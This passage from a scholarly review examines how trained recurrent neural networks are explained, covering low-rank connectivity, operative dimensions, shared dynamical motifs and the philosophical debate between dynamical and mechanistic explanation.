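The test does not show which of the three mechanisms the original network uses to ignore an input. Pagan and colleagues pointed out that a rank-one network cannot turn its selection vector when its state is described by firing rates, yet nearly all of their 1,000 trained networks turned theirs. A rank-one fit to one of those networks would have to reproduce its activity in another way. Valente and colleagues' networks may be different, and calculating the three terms for them would show whether they are.

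They also fitted networks to the monkey recordings of Mante and colleagues. Rank-one networks predicted conditions left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.66 for monkey A and 0.57 for monkey F. Silencing the units with small weights in the fitted networks (570 of 727 for monkey A and 389 of 574 for monkey F) had little effect on performance. This suggests that a minority of the recorded neurons carries out the computation, but the evidence comes from silencing model units, and the fits assume that the choice arises within the recorded area.

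Low-rank weights guarantee low-dimensional activity only if the input is low-dimensional too. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, study a linear network with one strong inhibitory pattern $u$ and weak random connections:

$$W = -10\,u u^{\mathsf T} + \text{weak random weights}$$

The steady response to a constant input $x$ is $(1 - W)^{-1}x$, where 1 is the identity matrix. Without the random weights, an input along $u$ produces a response one eleventh its size, while an input perpendicular to $u$ passes through unchanged. In a simulation with input in all directions, the activity was high-dimensional, and its variance along $u$ was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction. Principal component analysis would therefore rank the network's strongest connection pattern last.

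### How much of the weight matrix a task uses

Trained networks usually have high-rank weight matrices even when their activity is low-dimensional. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much of such a matrix the network needs. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on each of two tasks, context-dependent integration and the sine-wave task.

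Keeping only the largest components of the weight matrix works badly. In one integration network, a version with the 60 largest components chose correctly in both directions on the trials examined. Adding the 61st component made trials that should have ended in choice 1 end in choice 2. The extra component changed the motion only slightly, but the change came near the start of the trial, when a small deflection determines which way the state goes.

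Krause and colleagues therefore rank directions by how much their removal changes the network's motion at states it normally visits. At a state with firing rates $r$, removing the direction $a$ (a vector of length 1) from the outputs of $W$ changes the recurrent input by

$$W r - \big(W - a a^{\mathsf T} W\big) r = a\,(a \cdot W r)$$

This change is largest when $a$ points along $Wr$ and zero when $a$ is perpendicular to it. The method repeats the calculation at more than 100 states that the network visits and combines the results into a set of directions called operative dimensions. A similar procedure ranks the patterns that $W$ responds to.

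| Task | Largest components needed | Operative output dimensions needed | Operative input dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine wave | 86 | 29 | 41 |

(The figures for the largest components come from one example network per task, and "needed" means enough to keep the error below four times that of the full network.)

The equation makes the small numbers of output dimensions less surprising, because these dimensions are the main directions of the recurrent input $Wr$ along the network's usual path. Fewer than ten dimensions account for over 95 per cent of the variance in activity, so we would expect a modest number of directions of recurrent input to be enough.

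It also limits what Krause and colleagues can mean when they call much of the remaining structure "functionally irrelevant". The discarded weights have little effect on ordinary trials, but they may still determine what happens after the network is pushed into an unusual state. When Krause and colleagues chose the states at random instead of along the usual path, the resulting dimensions performed much worse for the same rank.

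The method does link the weights to the line attractors. Operative dimensions calculated from trials in one context worked poorly in the other, but those calculated from trials ending in one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. This fits a network that uses the same line attractor for both choices but different dynamics in each context. Inspecting the individual units or the weight matrix itself did not reveal this structure. Operative dimensions are patterns across the whole network, so the method links the weights to the dynamics without dividing the network into parts.

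Another way to look for the important weights is to subtract the network's initial random weights from its trained weights. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, found that this difference has a low effective rank, between 2 and 10 on three tasks. But the learned changes depend on the particular random weights the network started with. When they shuffled the initial weights and kept the learned changes, performance collapsed unless the initial weights were very weak. An explanation of the trained network therefore can't ignore the initial weights, even though they weren't designed for the task.

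### Shared motifs and damaged clusters

Networks trained on several tasks at once show more clearly how dynamics map onto units. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks that involve memory, categorisation and decisions. One input specifies the task. Apart from noise, all inputs are constant within each phase of a trial, so each phase has its own fixed points.

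Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two phases share fixed points by changing the input in small steps from its value in one phase to its value in the other and tracking the points along the way. In a network trained on MemoryPro, the angle-memory task, the ring that stores the angle during the delay turned smoothly into the ring that drives the response. A network that also learned MemoryAnti, which requires a response in the opposite direction, used one ring for both tasks. The tasks diverged earlier, when the stimulus led the state to a different stable point in each task.

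Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable pieces of dynamics "dynamical motifs". Much larger networks trained without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. The tracking method is better at showing that two phases share a motif than at showing that they don't, because a break along one path of inputs doesn't rule out a smooth transition along another.

Driscoll and colleagues then grouped the units of a 128-unit network by the task phases in which each unit's activity depended most on the stimulus, and silenced whole clusters. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points that process the stimulus hardly moved, but during the response the ring no longer rotated into the directions that the readout uses. Silencing another cluster disrupted responses in the direction opposite the stimulus and left MemoryPro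 almost unchanged. The boundaries between clusters are somewhat arbitrary, and two of the six reported lesions combined neighbouring clusters.

These selective effects depend on the type of unit. This network's units cannot have negative activity. Two non-negative patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, because every product in their dot product is zero or positive. Motifs that are kept from interfering therefore tend to use separate units. Tanh units can have negative activity. Driscoll and colleagues found similar relationships between task phases in tanh networks, but the motifs were spread across the units. Silencing a few of those units would probably disturb several motifs at once. As with the two-unit networks, networks with similar dynamics would then respond differently to the same kind of damage.

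The motifs also predicted what a network could learn quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some of the tasks, froze all the weights, and trained only a new task input for MemoryAnti. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory of the angle, learned MemoryAnti about as fast as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks included the memory but no opposite response learned it slowly and less reliably.

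### Two views of what is missing

On one view, the dynamics are the right level for explaining a trained network, because networks with different weights have them in common. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* takes the shared layout of fixed points as empirical support for treating recurrent networks as dynamical systems. The two-unit networks are a good example, since all three hold a memory because one mode has an eigenvalue of 1. The memory lasts equally long whether the feedback is excitatory or inhibitory, and an explanation that began with the individual weights could obscure this. Philosophers discuss such cases as multiple realisation. The argument is weaker where networks also differ in their dynamics, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* showed they can.

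On the other view, an explanation should also predict what happens when someone damages, edits or retrains the network, which requires knowing the weights. An analyst who knew only the eigenvalues or the shape of the trajectories could not have identified the kick-neurons or the two context populations as the units to silence, or found the connections that Langdon and Engel weakened in their context-dependent networks.

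Retraining provides evidence for both views. In experiments by Driscoll and colleagues, similarities in the dynamics were a good guide to transfer. The recurrent weights were frozen, so learning could only find a new input that used the existing dynamics. When the weights can change, the dynamics may not be a sufficient guide. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two networks with identical internal dynamics and identical outputs but different connectivity. Noise in the input did not distinguish them, but their outputs diverged once both began training on a new task.

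A network without recurrence is enough to show how this can happen. Consider two networks whose output for an input of 1 is $w \cdot b$. Both have input weights $b = (1, 0)$, but the readout weights $w$ are $(1, 0)$ in the first and $(1, 3)$ in the second. Unit 2 is silent in both, so they have the same activity and the same output, 1. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.05, raises the output to 1.10 in the first network and 1.55 in the second. The readout weight of 3 has no effect on the output while unit 2 is silent, but it makes the gradient for that unit's input weight large.

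How much the two views conflict depends on what "the dynamics" includes. In a rank-one linear network, the selection vector and the direction of the line attractor, written out unit by unit, predict the effect of deleting units. In any tanh network, dividing the units' slopes out of the full recurrent Jacobian at a single known state gives all the recurrent weights. An account loses this information about the weights when it keeps only a few modes and describes them without reference to the units. It can still explain why a memory lasts 1,000 steps, but it can't predict which units could be deleted without destroying the memory.

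## The philosophical dispute over dynamical and mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of cognitive science have argued since the 1990s about whether a system's dynamics can explain its behaviour without an account of its parts. Most of their examples are equations for simple human behaviour, but the disagreement applies equally to recurrent networks. In both cases, a few variables track how the whole system changes, and these variables might explain the behaviour or only summarise it.

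### A model of two moving fingers

The best-known example is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of 1985. People who move both index fingers from side to side at a low frequency settle into one of two patterns. The fingers either point inward and outward together (in phase) or move in parallel like windscreen wipers (anti-phase). At high frequencies only the in-phase pattern survives. The model has a single variable, the phase difference $\phi$:

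$$\dot{\phi} = -a \sin\phi - 2b \sin 2\phi$$

The ratio $b/a$ falls as the frequency rises. Both $\phi = 0$ and $\phi = \pi$ are fixed points, and each is stable if the right-hand side has a negative slope there. At 0 the slope is $-a - 4b$, which is always negative. At $\pi$ it is $a - 4b$, which is negative only while $b/a$ exceeds 0.25, so the anti-phase pattern should disappear at a critical frequency. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, adds that the model predicts people will stay in phase when they slow down again, because the in-phase attractor remains stable throughout.

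Kaplan and Craver regard this as an accurate description that explains nothing. In 2011 they proposed a condition for successful explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience, which Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, quotes in full. It has two parts:

- The variables have to correspond to "components, activities, properties, and organizational features of the target mechanism", meaning the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
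- The dependencies that the model posits among its variables, perhaps mathematical ones, have to correspond to "causal relations among the components of the target mechanism", which may be quantifiable.

The equation describes the phase and frequency of the fingers, which are features of the behaviour itself, and nothing in it stands for a nerve or a muscle. Zednik quotes Craver's argument that a summary of a phenomenon can answer some questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, but an explanation also shows why the summary holds and when it would stop holding.

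Langdon and Engel came close to testing this requirement directly in their work on context-dependent decisions, because they checked the connections of their small circuit against the trained network's weights. The selection vector of the same networks meets less of the requirement because it does not identify such connections. The circuit is therefore the better explanation by Kaplan and Craver's standard, if its nodes, which are patterns spread over many units, can count as components.

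### Explaining by laws

Van Gelder compared dynamical explanations of cognition to Newton's explanation of the motion of the planets. On this view, one explains a phenomenon by deducing it from a general law and the starting conditions, without breaking the system into parts. Philosophers call this a covering-law explanation. Chemero and Silberstein, who also defend dynamical explanation without mechanisms, point to a version of the finger model that describes how two people synchronize their movements. Other versions describe animal locomotion and speech. The model leaves out nerves and muscles, which then looks like an advantage because it allows the model to apply so widely.

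Gervais finds three arguments for the explanatory power of such models and rejects them all. The models make successful predictions, but a falling barometer also predicts a storm without explaining it. They support counterfactuals (claims about what would happen under other conditions), but the law behind these claims itself needs explaining. They also unify different phenomena, but a model's fit to other systems does not explain why a particular system behaves as it does.

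The false attractors in partly recorded circuits are a good test of the argument from counterfactuals. In the four-unit chain whose activity passes through four perpendicular patterns, a fit to the first four steps of unit 1 gives a perfect line attractor. This model supports a counterfactual, namely that if one adds 1 to the unit's activity, the increase will last. In the real chain, the push adds equally to all four patterns, and one of the four contributions drops out at each step:

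| Steps after adding 1 to unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase according to the fitted model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Increase in the chain | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The fitted law implies false counterfactuals that nothing in the recording contradicts. Anyone who defends explanation by laws must therefore require that a law imply true counterfactuals about interventions. A law that meets this condition already contains causal information, so defenders of explanation by laws are closer to Kaplan and Craver than the comparison with Newton suggests.

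### Mechanisms written as equations

Zednik agrees that the finger model offers a covering-law explanation but denies that it is typical. Like English, differential equations can describe a law or a mechanism, depending on what the terms stand for. He gives two examples of dynamical models that describe mechanisms.

One is a model of infant reaching by Thelen and colleagues (2001). Infants of 7 to 12 months who have repeatedly reached for a toy at place A often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy at B. The model represents the possible reaches as a field of locations $x$, each with an activation $u$:

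$$\tau \dot{u}(x,t) = -u(x,t) + S(x,t) + g[u(x');x]$$

The infant reaches for a location when that location's activation passes a threshold. The term $g$ determines how strongly locations excite or inhibit one another, and changes as the child develops. The input $S$ is the sum of contributions from the layout of the task, the latest cue and the memory of earlier reaches. Zednik interprets these contributions as the operations of a mechanism. The modellers could only speculate about where in the brain such a field might be, so the model is at best a sketch of that mechanism.

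The other example does contain a small recurrent network. Beer (2003) studied a simulated agent with 14 neurons (seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons). An evolutionary algorithm set the network's weights. An object falls towards the agent, which moves sideways to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Before doing either, it scans from side to side. To explain the scanning, Beer calculated the velocity the agent would settle into at each position if its sensory input stayed constant.

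This is close to a fixed-point analysis with the input held constant. The agent rarely has time to settle, because its movement keeps changing the input. When it enters a region where the steady velocity points the other way, it turns back if it stays long enough and otherwise overshoots. Changing the size of these regions changes how often the agent catches or avoids objects, so the analysis supports predictions about interventions.

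Zednik describes a mechanism whose parts are the embodied brain and the environment, rather than the 14 neurons. These two parts continually affect each other. Beer also calculated the contributions of four interneurons to the steady velocity, but Zednik takes this to describe a further, lower-level mechanism that explains the behaviour of the embodied brain. The division between brain and environment is easy to draw, but it would not help with a flip-flop or a sentiment classifier, because their outputs do not affect their later inputs. Any useful division in those cases has to be inside the network.

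A closer precedent is Elman's 1991 network, which learned to predict the next word of a sentence. A principal component analysis of its hidden layer revealed three operations: identifying whether a noun is singular or plural, whether it is a subject or an object, and what kind of verb the sentence contains. No single unit performs any of these, yet Zednik accepts them as operations of a mechanism. But principal components show only that the activity carries this information, not that the network uses it. Langdon and Engel, for example, could decode motion from their network's activity along a direction that hardly affected its choices.

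Zednik requires the parts of a mechanism to be working parts, which contribute to the behaviour. By this standard, the modifier subspace of the sentiment GRU is a better candidate for a working part than Elman's principal components, because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the effect of removing it.

Gervais accepts the mechanistic reading of these models but sees no need to choose between laws and mechanisms. The reaching model yields predictions from an equation and also describes component processes. The line-attractor account of a sentiment classifier similarly combines a general formula for each word's lasting effect with selection vectors calculated from the network's update rule.

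### Why different systems behave alike

Ross argued in 2015 that some neural explanations work because they leave out the mechanism. If systems with different parts behave alike, listing each system's parts does not explain the similarity. A more abstract model can explain it, but only if one can show why the omitted differences do not matter.

Sussillo and Barak's example of a slow point, the "ghost" left behind when two fixed points merge and vanish, illustrates what such a demonstration looks like. Let $y$ be the position along the slow path in their two-variable system. For small positive $a$ (a parameter that is zero when the fixed points merge), the motion along the path is approximately

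$$\dot{y} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y^2 + a)$$

The time needed to pass the ghost is then

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{2\,dy}{y^2 + a} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{a}}$$

so the delay doubles whenever $a$ falls to a quarter. Apart from special cases, every smooth system in which a stable point and a saddle have just merged has an equation of this form near the ghost, with different constants. The delay therefore grows in the same way whether the system consists of tanh units, ion channels or reacting chemicals. A full list of parts for each system would leave the shared square root unexplained.

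According to the argument from multiple realisation, different mechanisms can realise the same dynamics, so the dynamics explain what the mechanisms have in common. Some philosophers combine this argument with mechanism. On their structural view, a dynamical equation specifies relations without specifying the things that stand in them. The equation $\ddot{x} = -kx$ holds for a spring, a pendulum with small swings and a simple electric circuit, where $x$ is a distance, an angle or a charge respectively. Each system is a mechanism that realises the equation because its parts stand in the right relation. The same dynamical explanation applies to all three systems, while a mechanistic explanation describes how one of them works.

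Supporters of this view conclude that even the finger model meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because the phase difference is a relation between parts of the moving body. This conclusion seems premature. The phase difference may well be a property of the mechanism, as the first half of the requirement demands, but the equation makes the phase difference depend on its own present value. This dependence summarizes whatever the nerves and muscles do to couple the fingers, without identifying the causal relations that the second half demands.

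Trained networks also show the limits of the argument from multiple realisation. A shared arrangement of fixed points can explain why standard flip-flop networks store bits in similar ways, but not how Qian and Pehlevan's alternative networks perform the same task. An explanation also does not improve simply because it applies to more systems. For example, every successful flip-flop network holds the sign of the latest pulse on each input, but saying so does not explain how any of them works.

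### Dynamics as something separate from the mechanism

Kaplan and Craver treat a dynamical model as an incomplete description of a mechanism. Some of their critics reply that the model can be a complete description of something else, a dynamical system, which consists of the changes in the mechanism and whatever undergoes them. On this view, the mechanism and the dynamical system are made of the same neurons, but an event could destroy one without destroying the other.

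Suppose an experimenter silences the neurons whose individual firing rates climb towards a decision, but the remaining neurons still produce the same climb as a population. The mechanism has lost many of its parts, but the dynamics and the decision are unchanged. Now suppose all the neurons are in place, but on some trials the climb fails and the animal makes errors. The critics argue that in both cases the behaviour depends on the dynamics and not on which parts are present, so the dynamics have their own explanatory role.

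Ságodi and colleagues' pair of mutually inhibiting units seems to support this. A slight change in the strength of inhibition destroys the line of fixed points, although the two units and the kind of connection between them stay the same. A mechanist can answer that connection strength is part of a mechanism's organisation, so the mechanism has changed too. Kaplan and Craver's reference to quantifiable causal relations is compatible with this answer.

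The answer is hard to reject for an artificial network, because the architecture and learned parameters together determine the update rule. Noise can cause an error without any change in the weights, but it alters only the trajectory on that trial and leaves the attractors in place. The dynamics do not determine the weights, however, since many changes to the weights leave the relevant dynamics nearly the same. The critics' argument therefore shows that a dynamical description is coarser than a mechanistic one and sometimes better suited to the behaviour, but not that the dynamics are something beyond the mechanism.

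### Understanding as a fourth argument

Gervais defends models that fail the mapping requirement in a different way, by arguing that they can provide understanding. He means an ability rather than a feeling of insight. He adopts two criteria from De Regt and Dieks (2005). A phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it that also meets the usual logical, methodological and empirical requirements. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who knows that gas molecules move faster when heated can see that the pressure in a closed container will rise.

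His main example is Voss's model of anticipation, which Stepp and colleagues applied to the daily rhythms of mammals. One system, $x$, drives another, $y$:

$$\dot{x} = f(x), \qquad \dot{y} = g(y) + k\,\big(x - y(t-\tau)\big)$$

The driven system compares the driver's present state with its own state a time $\tau$ ago. If $f$ and $g$ are the same, then $y(t) = x(t+\tau)$ is a solution, because $y(t-\tau)$ equals $x(t)$, the coupling term vanishes, and $y$ follows the same equation as $x$. If this solution is stable, $y$ anticipates the driver by $\tau$ without any internal simulation of the future. Because the coupling runs in one direction, one driver can also drive many systems with different delays. Body temperature and hormone production might both anticipate the cycle of day and night in this way.

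Kaplan and Bechtel object that the model shows only how anticipation could work, because it doesn't specify any parts of the mammalian system. Gervais agrees that it specifies none, but maintains that it still lets scientists recognise consequences like these. He argues that this kind of understanding is necessary for explanation, but concedes that one could deny it is sufficient.

The sentiment classifiers show both the appeal and the weakness of this argument. Anyone who knows about the line attractor can see, without calculating, that "amazing" and "horrible" will roughly cancel and that neutral words will change little. Exact calculation with the linearised LSTM classified reviews poorly. The simple picture therefore gives some understanding that the calculation does not. But the picture also suggests that "not bad" will count as criticism, which is wrong for the GRU. A mistaken theory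 can be as intelligible as a correct one, so understanding cannot replace evidence about causes, and the empirical requirement in De Regt and Dieks's first criterion has to exclude the mistaken theories.

### Formalism, causes and detail

Part of the dispute persists because its participants treat three questions as one, although the answers are largely independent. The questions are whether the mathematics of dynamical systems is explanatory in itself, whether a particular model identifies causes, and how much detail an explanation needs.

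No formalism explains by itself. The equation $h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t)$ gives the whole mechanism of the accumulator in the first section, but it is a false account of the leaky unit that passes through the same states. This difference is in the networks and cannot be seen from the notation. Zednik's comparison with English is right about this, and it counts equally against both the claim that dynamical equations always explain and the claim that they only describe.

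Whether a model identifies causes is an empirical question, and philosophers on either side can accept the same evidence. For example, Vinograd and colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus, and their results support a causal claim about the circuit's dynamics whether or not one calls a line attractor a mechanism.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on what it is meant to explain. Kaplan wrote that adding mechanistically relevant details improves an explanation, and critics took him to mean that more detail is always better. Craver and Kaplan clarified in 2018 that only relevant details help. The slow mode may be enough to explain why "delicious" still affects the output a hundred words later. Explaining why "bad" counts as praise after "not" also requires the modifier subspace and the change in the input Jacobian. Explaining why silencing six particular units stops a network from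 switching requires the connections between units.

Kaplan and Craver can therefore be right that an explanation of how a system works must identify causes, even if Ross is right that it can leave out most of the system's parts. The two claims conflict only if every cause has to be a small component, such as a neuron or a single connection.

### What changes when the update rule is known

A fixed point in a trained network follows mathematically from the known update rule, whereas a fixed point in a brain is a hypothesis. The full update rule also meets Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement almost automatically, because each variable stands for a unit and each weight measures the influence of one unit on another. For artificial networks, meeting this requirement therefore does little to separate a good explanation from a copy of the network. The full rule still fails the test of intelligibility,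 because hardly anyone can foresee what the network will do from a thousand coupled equations. It is harder to simplify the rule without losing the causes of the behaviour.

Fixed-point analysis derives its simplified model from the network's own equations, which removes much of the worry that the model merely describes the network's behaviour. Craver wanted an explanation to show why a regularity holds and when it would fail. A linearisation comes with such a condition, because it holds only while the neglected quadratic term is small compared with the linear one. The finger equation alone has no such condition, although Kelso's account of how he and his colleagues derived it from coupled oscillators partly supplies one. The advantage disappears when an analyst fits a small model to a network's activity, because the fitted model is again a hypothesis.

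In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose a mechanistic approach for AI systems in general. They recommend studying complex trained systems as biologists study organisms, by identifying components and how these work together. They argue that explaining one decision at a time does not show how a system will respond to unfamiliar inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that a written label such as "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. They then found units that respond to both the image of a thing and its written name, which explains the error and makes it possible to predict similar ones.

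Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the same kind of work as decomposition (dividing a task into operations), localisation (finding what performs them) and recomposition (building a working model from the results). He cites researchers at OpenAI who traced the connections that detect curves in an image classifier and set out to rebuild the algorithm in a new network. The word-count model with modifiers is only a partial recomposition of the sentiment GRU, because the word-count model learned its own weights.

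### Whether a direction in state space is a part

Knowing the update rule does not settle what the parts of a network are. Kästner and Crook allow components to be distributed structures, including subspaces of a network's representations, and Rabiza lists activation patterns alongside neurons, layers and circuits. Rabiza admits that it may be unclear how network structures qualify as the entities of a mechanism. He assumes for the sake of argument that neurons qualify, as abstractions of hardware components.

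Directions in state space initially seem like poor candidates for components of a mechanism, because there are infinitely many of them, they overlap in the same units, and an analyst can choose almost any set as coordinates. Unlike a heart valve, which exists whether or not anyone identifies it, a direction might exist only in the analysis. The lack of a location is a smaller problem, since Kaplan and Craver themselves accept that a mechanism's components need not be confined to one place.

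Principal components depend partly on the scale the analyst chooses for each unit and on the inputs the network happened to receive. If two units vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.36, the first principal component lies along unit 1. Measuring unit 2 on a scale that doubles its values raises its variance to 1.44, and the first principal component then lies along unit 2, although the network is the same. The modes of the linearised network, which describe the dynamics near a state, do not change in this way, because an invertible change of coordinates preserves both the eigenvalues and the corresponding physical patterns.

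One should also be able to change a working part separately. In a linear network with distinct eigenvalues, a perturbation along one right eigenvector leaves all the other modes unchanged, because $\ell_b \cdot r_a = 0$ for any two different modes. One can also intervene on the connections between directions. When Langdon and Engel edited the weights to change one activity pattern's influence on another, the patterns behaved much as parts should.

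Still, not every mode is a part. A plane attractor has two eigenvalues of 1, and any two different directions in the plane can serve as its modes, so only the plane as a whole is a plausible part. A chain of four units has a single eigenvector, which cannot represent its four links. In a nonlinear network, the modes also change from state to state, and they can interact, as the displacement caused by "not" interacts with the effect of the next word. Anyone who claims that a direction is a part therefore has to specify the range of states for which the claim holds.

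Units are still the better parts for predicting the effects of deletions. But pushing the state along a direction also has definite effects, so units are not the only real causes. In software, such a push is as easy as changing a single unit, but in an animal, experimenters can stimulate only cells and so can only approximate a push along a chosen direction. This makes it harder to show that the direction is a working part of the animal's circuit.
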